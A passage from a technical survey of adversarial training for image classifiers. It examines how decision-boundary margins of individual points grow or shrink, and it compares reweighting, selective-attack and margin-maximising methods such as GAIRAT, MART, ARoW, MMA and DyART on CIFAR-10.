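| Robust at the best, not at the last | 10.2% | 7.3% |
| Robust at the last, not at the best | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Robust at neither | 52.1% | 48.7% |

With PGD training, robust accuracy fell by a net 6.9 percentage points between the best and final checkpoints, with 13.5% of all test images either gaining or losing robustness. Of the images that were robust at the best checkpoint, 23% were no longer robust at the final one. The final network still classified more than 95% of these images correctly without an attack, so the boundary had not crossed them, but their margins had shrunk from above 8/255 to below it, as far as a twenty-step attack can determine.

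So some losses last for dozens of epochs, even while other images gain. But these images were robust at the first checkpoint and became vulnerable later, whereas Xu and colleagues measured points that were already vulnerable. More than half of the test images were robust at neither checkpoint, and an image whose margin fell from 6/255 to 3/255 would be counted among them. The network also never trained on the tracked images, which came from the test set, and robust overfitting sets in during this period. Comparing two checkpoints from early in training, when robust accuracy is still rising, would be more informative about ordinary progress.

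Individual points can also lose robustness when developers replace one trained network with another. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) found that when an update improves a model's overall robustness, some adversarial examples that failed against the old model can still succeed against the new one. The paper calls these cases "negative flips", a term from earlier work on ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning the new model under a constraint that preserves robustness where the old model had it reduced the number of flips.

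*MemLoss* (2025) shows gains being lost on a much shorter timescale, from one epoch to the next. In a toy problem with two classes of points in the plane, the boundary after epoch 116 fitted the adversarial examples from that epoch but misclassified some from epoch 115. This would be expected if the boundary moved back and forth as the attacks changed, often reversing earlier losses. A two-dimensional example can't establish how common that is in image classifiers.

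### Is there room for every margin?

A conflict is unavoidable if two points of different classes lie too close together. Let A and B be correctly classified points with different labels. Every input closer to A than $R(A)$ gets A's label, and every input closer to B than $R(B)$ gets B's label. If $R(A) + R(B)$ exceeded the distance between the points, some input on the straight line between them would lie within both ranges and need two labels at once. Therefore

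$$R(A) + R(B) \le \|A - B\|_p.$$

The argument holds for any classifier, any number of classes and any norm, as long as all three distances use the same norm. In the worked example, A and B are 0.5 apart and their margins add up to 0.5, the most the bound allows. No classifier could therefore have given A the same gain with a smaller loss for B. At a budget of 0.4, at most one of the two points can be safe.

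To see how close images of different classes are in practice, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, next to the usual budget. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

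| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Two of the datasets needed cleaning first. SVHN contains one image that appears twice with different labels and one very noisy image, and Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger in every dataset, at least 0.220 in CIFAR-10.

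In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels is 54/255 apart. The margins of two vulnerable points add up to less than 16/255, so any pair with different labels has at least 38/255 to spare. The distances between pairs therefore do not make the conflicts that Xu and colleagues observed unavoidable.

Because there is slack between every pair, one classifier can give all the training points the required margin at once. Labeling each input by its nearest training image gives every training image a margin of at least half the distance to the nearest image of another class, because any input within that range is closer to the original image than to any image of another class. On CIFAR-10, this margin would be at least 27/255 for every training image. Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for whole distributions. If all possible images of different classes are at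 least $2r$ apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives every possible image a margin of at least $r$. As a proof of concept, they also built neural networks that were accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

Overlaps between more than two neighbourhoods matter at larger budgets. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) represents each training example as a vertex in a graph and links any group of examples whose neighbourhoods within the budget overlap. A linear program on this graph gives the lowest loss any classifier could reach on these examples against the attacker. Where neighbourhoods of different classes don't overlap, as in CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lowest loss is zero.

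The existence of such a classifier doesn't guarantee that training can find it from a limited number of images, or that it would work on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems in which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists. The label can be read from one input value, so a simple linear rule with perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn. The robust rule depends on the other values through one of a huge number of possible functions, and a learner would need far more examples to identify the right one. Yang and colleagues found a milder form of this difficulty in practice. Adversarial training and TRADES had large gaps between training and test accuracy, both with and without attacks. The distances between images rule out one explanation for conflicting dynamics, but they don't show that a better algorithm could avoid those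 dynamics on images it hasn't seen.

### Shared parameters, capacity and the loss

Every image shares the network's parameters with every other, and the speed formula shows how one affects another. Let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the attacked version of image $j$ and $p_j$ the probability that the network gives to its true class there. With cross-entropy averaged over a batch of $n$ images, image $j$ pushes the parameters in the direction that raises its soft logit margin $\tilde\phi$ at $\tilde{x}_j$, with strength $1 - p_j$. Inserting the whole update into the formula gives the speed for image $i$:

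$$s_i = \frac{1}{n\,\|\nabla_x \phi(x_i^*)\|_q} \sum_{j=1}^{n} (1 - p_j)\; \nabla_\theta \phi(x_i^*) \cdot \nabla_\theta \tilde\phi(\tilde{x}_j).$$

A negative term means that training on image $j$ moves the boundary towards image $i$. In the example with A and B, the sum for A is +1.10 from A plus −1.05 from B, which gives the speed of 0.05 found above. The factor $1/n$ is absent because the loss in that example was a sum rather than an average.

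Shared parameters don't always cause a conflict. If we move the two points vertically to C = (0.2, 2) and D = (−0.3, −2), about 4 apart, their margins are still 0.2 and 0.3 and their pulls are still 0.550 and 0.525. The second weight now rises, which tilts the boundary away from both points. The speeds are +4.32 for C and +4.27 for D, and each point's pull adds to the other's gain.

If the classifier could change only $b$, however, the boundary would have to stay vertical. The speeds would be +0.025 and −0.025, even though the plane has room for margins of about 2 on both sides. Limited capacity here means that the network lacks the parameters to use that room.

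For a single batch, some change to a ResNet-18's parameters probably enlarges every vulnerable margin. Such a change exists unless a weighted sum of the gradients $\nabla_\theta \phi(x_i^*)$, with no negative weights, cancels to exactly zero. That happens for A and B, whose gradients are opposite. In a network with about 11 million parameters, the gradients of a few hundred images are unlikely to cancel. Most likely, then, a direction without any conflict existed in both of the updates that Xu and colleagues examined, but training on the loss moved the parameters in a different direction.

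This happens because adversarial training minimises an average and does not constrain any one image's speed. The strength $1 - p_j$ is close to 1 for images that the network gets badly wrong under attack, and close to 0 for those it classifies correctly with confidence. An image that the network misclassifies even without an attack therefore pulls the boundary strongly towards itself, which may reduce the margin of a correctly classified image on the other side.

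An image's own term in the sum can reduce its margin, because the gradient at the attacked image may differ from the gradient at the closest boundary point. So even without the influence of other images, a vulnerable point's worst case can improve while its margin shrinks, as in the earlier table of possible updates.

*Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a different conflict, between the gradients of the loss on clean images and the loss on attacked images. It finds that this conflict worsens as the attack budget grows on synthetic data, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The conflict affects methods that add the two losses together. The standard objective of Mądry and colleagues uses only attacked images, so it avoids this conflict but can still produce conflicts between points.

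Capacity matters more over a whole training run, because an update that suits one batch may harm thousands of images outside it. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* offers some evidence on this. For each of several architectures, it trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and kept each network from the epoch with its best robust test accuracy. It then counted the training images that all 60 networks misclassified under a ten-step PGD attack. The count was 8,979 of 50,000 images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,697 for the much larger WideResNet-28-10.

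More capacity thus lets at least one network protect most of the images that no smaller network protects, but it did not make protection more consistent. In all 60 networks, 21,899 images resisted the attack for ResNet-18 and 19,610 for WideResNet-28-10. For ResNet-18, the safety of another 22,884 images, or 46% of the training set, at 8/255 depended on the training method or the random seed. That group would be much smaller if hard limits of the data or the architecture determined which images end up vulnerable.

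A larger budget also requires the network to achieve more at once, and more training images fail. With ResNet-18, only 38 training images failed in all 60 networks when both training and testing used a budget of 2/255. The count was 642 at 4/255, 5,217 at 8/255 (the figure given above), and 7,865 at 10/255. These counts include images that the network misclassified without any attack. They were also taken after training, so they can't show which way the boundary was moving.

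*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* randomly reassigned the labels of the hardest images, those that no ResNet-18 had protected, and then ran ordinary adversarial training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on them, and robust test accuracy declined late in training just as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of easy images severely damaged test robustness. These results suggest that the network gains its margins on the hard images late in training by memorising them individually, whatever their labels, over the same epochs in which many test images lose their margins. The timing alone doesn't prove that this memorisation causes the decline, which might have occurred without the hard images.

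A further indication comes from adversarial distillation, which changes the loss. A new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing robust network (the teacher) on attacked images, so when the teacher is uncertain, the student can match it with less confident predictions. One teacher was very uncertain on the hard images, with an average entropy of 1.91 out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Its ResNet-18 student reached 55.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Another teacher was almost certain about the same images, with an entropy of 0.20, and its student reached only 41.9%, although that teacher was more robust (63.4% against 56.9% under AutoAttack).

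At a budget of 2/255, where almost every image can be made robust, the gap between the two students shrank from 13.6 percentage points to 0.7. The teachers differ in more than their certainty, but across a set of 19 teachers, uncertainty on the hard images had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's robustness, while the teacher's own robustness did not predict it. With the architecture and training images unchanged, the emphasis the loss placed on images the student could not make robust strongly affected how many test images had margins above the budget.

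## Does giving vulnerable points more weight enlarge their margins?

Adversarial training minimises an average loss over images, so an obvious way to protect vulnerable points is to give their losses more weight. The best-known such method, geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), beat plain adversarial training by about six percentage points under PGD but did 15 points worse than it under AutoAttack. Methods with less extreme weights have scored within a few points of plain adversarial training, some above and some below.

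The argument for weighting is that networks have limited capacity. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a ResNet-18 easily fits every clean training image in CIFAR-10 but still fails to fit many of the attacked ones after 100 epochs of adversarial training. Larger networks reduced this error only modestly. If a network can't fit every attacked image, training on those that already resist the attack wastes capacity. These images become more numerous during training until they dominate the average loss, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues blame for robust overfitting.

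Extra weight can make a small margin grow faster, but another point's margin may shrink as a result. In the earlier example with two points on opposite sides of a line, A had a margin of 0.2 and B had a margin of 0.3. An unweighted update moved the boundary away from A at a speed of 0.05 and toward B at the same speed. Giving A's loss a weight of 1.5 and B's a weight of 0.5 raises both speeds to 1.12. A's margin then grows more than 20 times as fast, but B, which is also vulnerable at the budget of 0.4, loses margin just as quickly.

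### Counting attack steps

To set the weights, GAIRAT needs an estimate of every training image's margin in every epoch. It uses a number that PGD supplies almost for free: the count κ of steps for which the image keeps its correct label. With at most $K$ steps, the weight is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big],$$

divided by the total for the batch. The parameter λ shifts the balance between images, and a very large λ gives them all equal weight. In their main test, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used $K = 10$ and λ = 0, and kept the weights equal for the first 60 of 120 epochs because early step counts mean little. Before division by the batch total, the weights are:

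| Steps survived (κ) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

A count of 0 means the network misclassifies the image even without an attack. A count of 10 means PGD never succeeded, so an image whose margin is just larger than the attack budget gets the same weight as one whose margin is far larger.

The step counts also measure distance poorly inside the budget. Each step changed pixel values by 0.007 and the budget was 0.031, so an attack moving in a straight line reaches the edge of the budget on its fifth step. An image that survives eight steps is still vulnerable; the attack just needed more steps to change the model's prediction. But its weight is about 400 times smaller than that of an image that survives two.

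A different attack can need a very different number of steps. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an image on which PGD stalled after about 14 steps and had still failed after 50. A version with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded on step 15. GAIRAT would have treated this vulnerable image as one of the safest.

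### Weights from predicted probabilities

Wang, Liu and colleagues replaced the step count with the probability margin. Their method, margin-aware instance reweighting learning (MAIL), normally measures it at the attacked image $\tilde{x}$:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(\tilde{x}), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)}}.$$

MAIL then rescales the weights to average 1. Its margin measure is continuous and depends only on where the attack ends, not on how many steps it took.

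One version, MAIL-AT, applies the weights to the standard adversarial loss, with γ = 10 and β = −0.5. An attacked image that the network gets wrong with near certainty has a weight of 0.99, while one with a probability margin of −0.2 has a weight of only 0.05, even though the network misclassifies both. MAIL-TRADES weights the second term of the TRADES loss and leaves the clean loss unweighted. With γ = 2 and β = 0, its weights vary much less, and no image can have more than about seven times the weight of another.

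Probability margins depend on the scale of the logits, a weakness that step counts don't share so directly. In a two-class network, an attacked image with a logit margin of −0.2 has a probability margin of −0.10 and a MAIL-AT weight of 0.018 before rescaling. Multiplying all logits by ten changes the probability margin to −0.76 and the weight to 0.93, although the boundary hasn't moved.

Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) emphasizes images that the network misclassifies without any attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, based the method on an experiment with a small CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 13% of its training images. Retraining the network without perturbing those images greatly reduced its robustness on test images, while leaving the same number of correctly classified images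 unperturbed made little difference.

The MART loss for one image is

$$-\log p_y(\tilde{x}) - \log\Big(1 - \max_{j \neq y} p_j(\tilde{x})\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attack changes the predicted probabilities. The first two terms have the same weight for every image. The third is weighted by $1 - p_y(x)$, which depends on the model's confidence on the clean image. This weight is largest for misclassified images, which have no margin to enlarge.

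Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, moved the weight to the attacked image. Their method, anti-robust weighted regularization (ARoW), minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{clean}}(x, y) + 2\lambda\,\big(1 - p_y(\tilde{x})\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is a cross-entropy loss with slightly softened labels. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.2 under attack. This image is plainly vulnerable, but its weight is 0.05 in MART and 0.8 in ARoW.

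ARoW's weight comes from an upper bound on robust error. The bound is the natural error plus the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack and whose true class then has a probability below one half. If that probability is above one half, the attacked image is classified correctly, so if its label changed, the attack corrected a mistake that the natural error already counts. Yang, Kong and Kim acknowledge that the actual loss is not an upper bound on robust error, because the KL divergence can be smaller than the error it replaces.

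On a WideResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 55.15% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget, compared with 54.31% for TRADES and 53.98% for plain adversarial training. Softened labels explain only part of the gain over TRADES, because ARoW reached 55.01% without them, while TRADES reached 54.66% with them.

To see which images benefited, Yang, Kong and Kim grouped test images by the probability that a plain adversarially trained network gave the true class under attack. Among images below 0.5, ARoW protected 1,365 from ten-step PGD and TRADES protected 1,262. Above 0.5, the counts were 4,556 and 4,493, so ARoW's gain over TRADES was larger among the more vulnerable images, as intended. Under AutoAttack, however, ARoW protected slightly fewer images below 0.3 than MART did (148 against 150).

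These are net counts from finished networks, so they don't show how many images lost protection or how far the boundary moved from any image. The studies that introduced GAIRAT, MAIL and MART also evaluated their methods by robust accuracy and didn't measure each point's input margin.

### Margins under AutoAttack

Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack to test several of these methods on CIFAR-10, with WideResNet-28-10 networks and five ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 and an estimate of the margin distribution, in units of 1/255, based on the accuracies at the other budgets.

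| Method | Robust at 8/255 | Misclassified | Margin 0–4 | 4–8 | 8–16 | Above 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 53.20% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 18.0% | 37.1% | 16.1% |
| TRADES | 54.28% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 16.4% | 32.7% | 21.6% |
| MART | 52.91% | 16.6% | 13.2% | 17.3% | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| MAIL-TRADES | 50.14% | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.0% | 33.2% | 17.0% |
| GAIRAT | 38.16% | 13.4% | 22.0% | 26.5% | 30.6% | 7.6% |

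GAIRAT leaves 48% of test images correctly classified but vulnerable at 8/255, against 32% for plain adversarial training. The share with margins below 4/255, the group that should have benefited most, is about 50% larger with GAIRAT. GAIRAT also has less than half as many images with margins above 16/255. The boundary may have moved towards images whose losses had little weight, but comparing two distributions can't show which images' margins changed.

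The difference between MART and plain adversarial training at 8/255 is about the size of the variation between runs. MART has slightly fewer vulnerable images, but only because it misclassifies more images.

MAIL-TRADES scores four points below TRADES here, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues found it 2.5 points ahead on a ResNet-18 and 0.5 ahead on a WideResNet-32-10. Their more aggressive version, MAIL-AT, trailed plain adversarial training on both networks, by 0.7 and 1.4 points. Xu and colleagues used a different learning-rate schedule and averaged the weights over training, so the gain from MAIL-TRADES may depend on the training recipe. They also used accuracy under PGD to decide when to stop training, which may have favoured GAIRAT checkpoints that resisted PGD well but were not the most robust.

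### Why PGD overrated GAIRAT

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported 57.81% accuracy for GAIRAT under twenty-step PGD, compared with 51.96% for plain adversarial training, both on a WideResNet-32-10. Yang, Kong and Kim later measured the accuracy of the same GAIRAT networks under two attacks and found 67.27% under PGD but 46.41% under AutoAttack. For TRADES, the gap was only 2.5 points.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, traced much of the gap to gradient masking. They multiplied the logits by ten inside the attack, which doesn't move the decision boundary, and GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD fell from about 54% to 44%. The same change made PGD weaker against plain adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Running PGD for more steps had not revealed the masking.

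The scale seems to matter because the cross-entropy gradient pushes the attack towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, its strongest rival has 0.9 and the other eight classes have 0. The rival gets only 24% of the total push, although it is the easiest class to reach. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises its share to 99.9%. GAIRAT's weights could produce such small logit gaps, because training does little to raise the network's confidence on images with weights near zero.

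Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that about four-fifths of CIFAR-10 training images had GAIRAT weights below 0.2.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had already acknowledged that GAIRAT is weak against the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which targets the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. They reported that accuracy fell to around 40% for both GAIRAT and plain adversarial training. They argued that a network trained on one attack can't be expected to resist all others, and that training should include examples from every known attack.

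Later tests undermine that defence. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 experiments, plain adversarial training also used only PGD examples, but its accuracy under C&W was 51.61%, compared with 39.86% for GAIRAT. Gao and colleagues trained GAIRAT on C&W examples and saw the same drop under C&W.

The best AutoAttack accuracy in the GAIRAT paper was 59.64%, from a WideResNet-28-10 trained with 500,000 extra images. An earlier method without such weighting reached 59.53% with the same architecture and extra data. This version of GAIRAT gave each image's PGD example a weight $w$ and its C&W example a weight $1-w$, so every image kept a total weight of 1. The result is therefore not evidence for giving safe images less weight.

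Gao and colleagues built their fix for GAIRAT, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), on a similar principle. LRAT weights each attacked version of an image by how badly that attack fools the network. If these weights add up to less than a fixed minimum, the clean image gets the difference. They had found that the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same 10,000 that were most vulnerable to C&W, so a single ranking would neglect some images that another attack could break. On a ResNet-18, LRAT reached 48.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 32.57% for GAIRAT and 48.57% for plain adversarial training. LRAT therefore recovered the accuracy that GAIRAT had lost but did not measurably improve on plain adversarial training.

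### Giving each image its own budget

Weighting an image changes how much it influences the boundary, while changing its perturbation budget changes the perturbed input at which training is meant to raise the logit margin. The choice of input matters because raising the logit margin at an input beyond the boundary doesn't guarantee a larger input margin. Ding and colleagues argue that using the same budget for every image is probably suboptimal because some images are more ambiguous than others. Their MMA training sets the budget for each correctly classified image to its current margin.

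Friendly adversarial training does something similar without estimating the margin. It stops PGD when the predicted label changes, or a few steps later, so images near the boundary tend to receive smaller perturbations. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 comparison, it raised clean accuracy from 84.86% to 87.97% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 44.90% to 43.90%, so it didn't increase the share of images with margins above 8/255.

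### Choosing which images to attack

Recent work on selective adversarial training takes weighting to an extreme by attacking only some images and training on the rest unperturbed, mainly to save computation. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (Ye, Wang and Bhandare, 2025) attacks 25% of each batch, choosing images with probability proportional to $1/|\phi(x)|$, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. This favours clean images with logit margins near zero, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. A badly misclassified image is unlikely to be selected, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL would give it a large weight.

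Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, argued that a logit margin can't reveal how quickly the output changes around an image. Their method, AGAT, alters each image with a random transformation $T$, such as a flip, a shifted crop or the erasure of a patch, and computes

$$s(x) = \frac{\|z(x) - z(T(x))\|_2}{\|x - T(x)\|_2 + \eta},$$

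where η is a small constant. It then attacks the 20% or 30% of images in each batch with the highest scores.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 under PGD, with forty steps in the first study and fifty in the second. One study used a ResNet-18 and the other a close variant of it.

| Images attacked | Ye and colleagues, 25% selected | Asante and colleagues, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|
| All | 38.02% | 36.09% |
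| Selected by logit margin | 40.25% | 31.92% |
| Selected at random | 30.23% | 31.95% |
| Selected by local stability | not tested | 38.49% |

Selecting images by logit margin beat random selection by ten points in the first study but made no difference in the second. Ye and colleagues reported that the method took 22% less time than attacking every image, but in Asante and colleagues' runs it increased the time from 19 minutes to about 100. Their implementations probably differ in some important way.

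AGAT also beat full adversarial training on two harder datasets when it attacked 30% of images. It scored 18.74% against 14.21% on CIFAR-100, and 13.70% against 8.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST it came within about 0.1 points of full adversarial training. When it attacked 20% of images, it cut training time by 14% on CIFAR-10 and by about half on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet.

The local-stability score measures only part of what determines a margin. An image's margin is roughly its logit margin divided by how steeply the logit margin changes near the image. Ye and colleagues select images by logit margin, while AGAT's score is closer to a measure of steepness, so AGAT may choose an image whose logit margin is steep but large enough for the image to be safe. Asante and colleagues prove that their score never exceeds the greatest local steepness, provided that the altered image stays within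 the neighbourhood under study. A flip or an erased patch usually changes some pixels by far more than 8/255, so the proof gives little information about steepness within the attack budget.

Full adversarial training was also a weak baseline in both studies. Rice and colleagues had reached about 53% accuracy under PGD with an early-stopped ResNet-18, about 15 points more than these baselines. Ye and colleagues' attack may have been weak, because their undefended network kept 11.55% accuracy under PGD, while Asante and colleagues' kept none. Asante and colleagues used only PGD, and Ye and colleagues reported only PGD results, although they listed AutoAttack among their tests. Neither study measured input margins for individual images, so the gains could come from larger margins or from the kind of gradient masking that inflated GAIRAT's scores.

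## Does maximising margins directly work better?

Methods that reweight images still train on a classification loss, and any growth in the margins is a side effect. Some researchers have instead put the input margin into the training objective. The strongest result comes from Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which Xu and colleagues designed in 2023 to reduce conflicting dynamics. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.5 percentage points higher than that of plain adversarial training and 0.4 points higher than that of TRADES. In the same comparison, the older MMA training was nine points below plain adversarial training. The oldest of the three methods, which uses a linear estimate of the margin in its loss, has shown almost no robustness under AutoAttack.

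All three have to work out how a margin changes when the model's parameters change. Training requires this, but the search that finds the margin doesn't provide it.

### Estimating the margin at the image

Elsayed and colleagues avoided the search in 2018 by using the linear distance formula. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a wrong class $j$, their loss is

$$\max\left\{0,\ \gamma - \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|_q}\right\},$$

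where γ is a target distance and the fraction is the estimated distance to the boundary with class $j$. A correctly classified image pays for the amount by which it falls short of γ. For a misclassified image the estimate is negative, so it pays for γ plus the distance back to the boundary. The full loss takes the sum or the maximum over the wrong classes, and adds some cross-entropy to speed up training. The same formula works at a hidden layer if the layer's output replaces $x$, and in their tests networks with margins at several layers did better than networks with a margin at the input alone.

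The denominator is already a gradient, so differentiating it with respect to the parameters requires second derivatives, which use a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treated the denominator as a constant within each update and recomputed it at the next one. On MNIST, this made little difference to accuracy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, a much smaller increase than in adversarial training, where seven PGD steps mean about eight times as many gradient computations.

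However, freezing the denominator creates an incentive to enlarge the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1.1 raises both the numerator and the denominator by 10%, so the estimate stays the same and the boundary doesn't move. But an update that holds the denominator fixed counts only the rise in the numerator. The next forward pass cancels the apparent gain, and the following update favours larger logits again.

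The target margins were also far too large to achieve. For CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues set γ to 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000, the same at every layer where they applied the loss. A pixel value can change by at most 1, or 255 on the other common scale, so no ℓ∞ margin can come close to these targets. The linear estimate can reach them only where the logits are almost flat around the image, which doesn't mean the boundary is far away. Everywhere else, the slope of the loss is the same for an image on the boundary as for one at a safe distance, so the loss gives vulnerable points no priority.

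Elsayed and colleagues tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.1 (25.5/255), the margin network kept 44% accuracy under the one-step attack and a cross-entropy network kept 33%. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that 30 ImageNet models built to be robust averaged 46.69% under AutoAttack at only 4/255. The cross-entropy network had no defence, so its 33% accuracy at six times that budget is evidence that the one-step attack was weak. We can therefore infer little about the margin network's true margins from its 11-point advantage.

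### Training at the closest boundary point

MMA training starts from an explicit margin objective. Ding and colleagues wanted to minimise

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \max\{0,\ d_{\max} - R(x_i)\} \;+\; c \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} L(f(x_j), y_j),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the margin beyond which an image no longer counts and $c$ balances the two sums. Their theorem, that raising the logit margin at an image's closest boundary point enlarges its margin, lets them replace the first sum with an ordinary loss. In practice MMA minimises the cross-entropy at the closest boundary point of each correctly classified image whose margin is below $d_{\max}$, and the cross-entropy of each misclassified image as it stands.

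To find the boundary point, MMA keeps a perturbation length for every training image. It runs PGD with that length as the budget, then searches along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the point where the loss crosses zero. It stores the new length for the next time the image is used in training.

The stored length matters because PGD with too large a budget can pick the wrong direction. Suppose the logit gap to class A is 1 and falls by 2 per unit of distance in one direction, while the gap to class B is 4 and falls by 5 per unit in another. The boundaries are then 0.5 and 0.8 away. With a budget of 2, the gaps fall to −3 and −6, so an attack that minimises the gap moves towards B and the search returns 0.8. On the next visit the budget is 0.8, which gives gaps of −0.6 and 0, so the attack moves towards A and finds the true margin of 0.5. MMA starts every image at a small length,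 which favours the nearer boundary.

When the network was trained this way alone, its loss became very flat between an image and its perturbed version, and it was harder for PGD to find good directions. To fix this, Ding and colleagues added the cross-entropy of the clean images, with a weight of one third, compared with two thirds for the boundary points. This helped, but part of each update now raises the logit margin at the image instead of at the boundary.

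MMA also departs from the original objective by leaving out the division by steepness in the formula for boundary speed. For a single image this affects only the step size, but in a batch it also affects which margins grow and which shrink. Suppose an update raises $\phi$ by 0.3 at one image's boundary point, where the steepness is 30, and lowers it by 0.2 at another's, where the steepness is 3. The summed cross-entropy at the two points falls, so MMA accepts the update, even though the first margin grows by only 0.01 and the second shrinks by 0.067.

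### What MMA did to the margins

Ding and colleagues tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. Adversarial training with a budget of 2.5 left 37.8% of them with margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% under MMA with $d_{\max} = 3$. That is a large improvement for the most exposed images, but about a hundred still had practically no margin, so the claim in *MMA Training* that the method enlarges the margins of all training points is too strong. Misclassified images count as having zero margin, so part of the difference may arise because a budget of 2.5 greatly reduces clean accuracy.

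The test-set results, measured in ℓ∞, look different. The table shows margin distributions, in units of 1/255, calculated from robust accuracies at budgets from 0 to 32/255. The last column is the area under each accuracy curve, which equals the average margin if misclassified images are assigned a margin of zero.

| Training | Misclassified | 0–4 | 4–8 | 8–16 | Above 16 | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
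| Adversarial, ε = 8 | 14.9% | 17.4% | 21.3% | 34.1% | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 16 | 31.1% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 23.4% | 22.7% | 8.8 |
| MMA, $d_{\max}$ = 32 | 15.6% | 19.5% | 17.6% | 28.3% | 18.9% | 8.9 |
| TRADES | 15.1% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 34.7% | 18.2% | 9.3 |

MMA has a larger average margin than adversarial training at 8/255 and many more images with margins above 16/255, but it also has more images in the most vulnerable group, with margins below 4/255. Because $d_{\max}$ was far above any margin the network could reach on most images, MMA's objective rewarded a given increase in margin equally for vulnerable and safe images.

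TRADES, which never computes a margin, has the largest average. Ding and colleagues downloaded that network instead of training it alongside theirs, so the comparison isn't controlled. MMA does have a practical advantage over training with a fixed budget. Raising $d_{\max}$ from 12 to 32 only lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.4%, while adversarial training at 24/255 failed to learn anything.

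These figures also overstate MMA's robustness. Ding and colleagues attacked each image 320 times, using ten PGD runs on the network itself and 310 perturbations transferred from other networks, and the MMA network kept 47.18% accuracy at 8/255. AutoAttack later reduced this to 41.44%. Ding and colleagues had checked for gradient masking with a gradient-free attack, which found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, but they ran it on only 100 test images. In a sample that size, a gap of 5.7 points is about six images, which the gradient-free attack might also have missed.

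### DyART's soft boundary

DyART keeps the idea of training at the closest boundary point and computes the gradient of the margin itself. It finds that point with FAB, the minimum-norm attack. The standard way to run FAB is to linearise the boundary with each wrong class, which requires a separate gradient for every class at every step. That is nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and 199 on Tiny-ImageNet. DyART replaces the highest wrong-class logit with a smooth function of all of them, so that one gradient is enough:

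$$\phi_\beta(x) = z_y(x) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{j \neq y} \exp\big(\beta z_j(x)\big).$$

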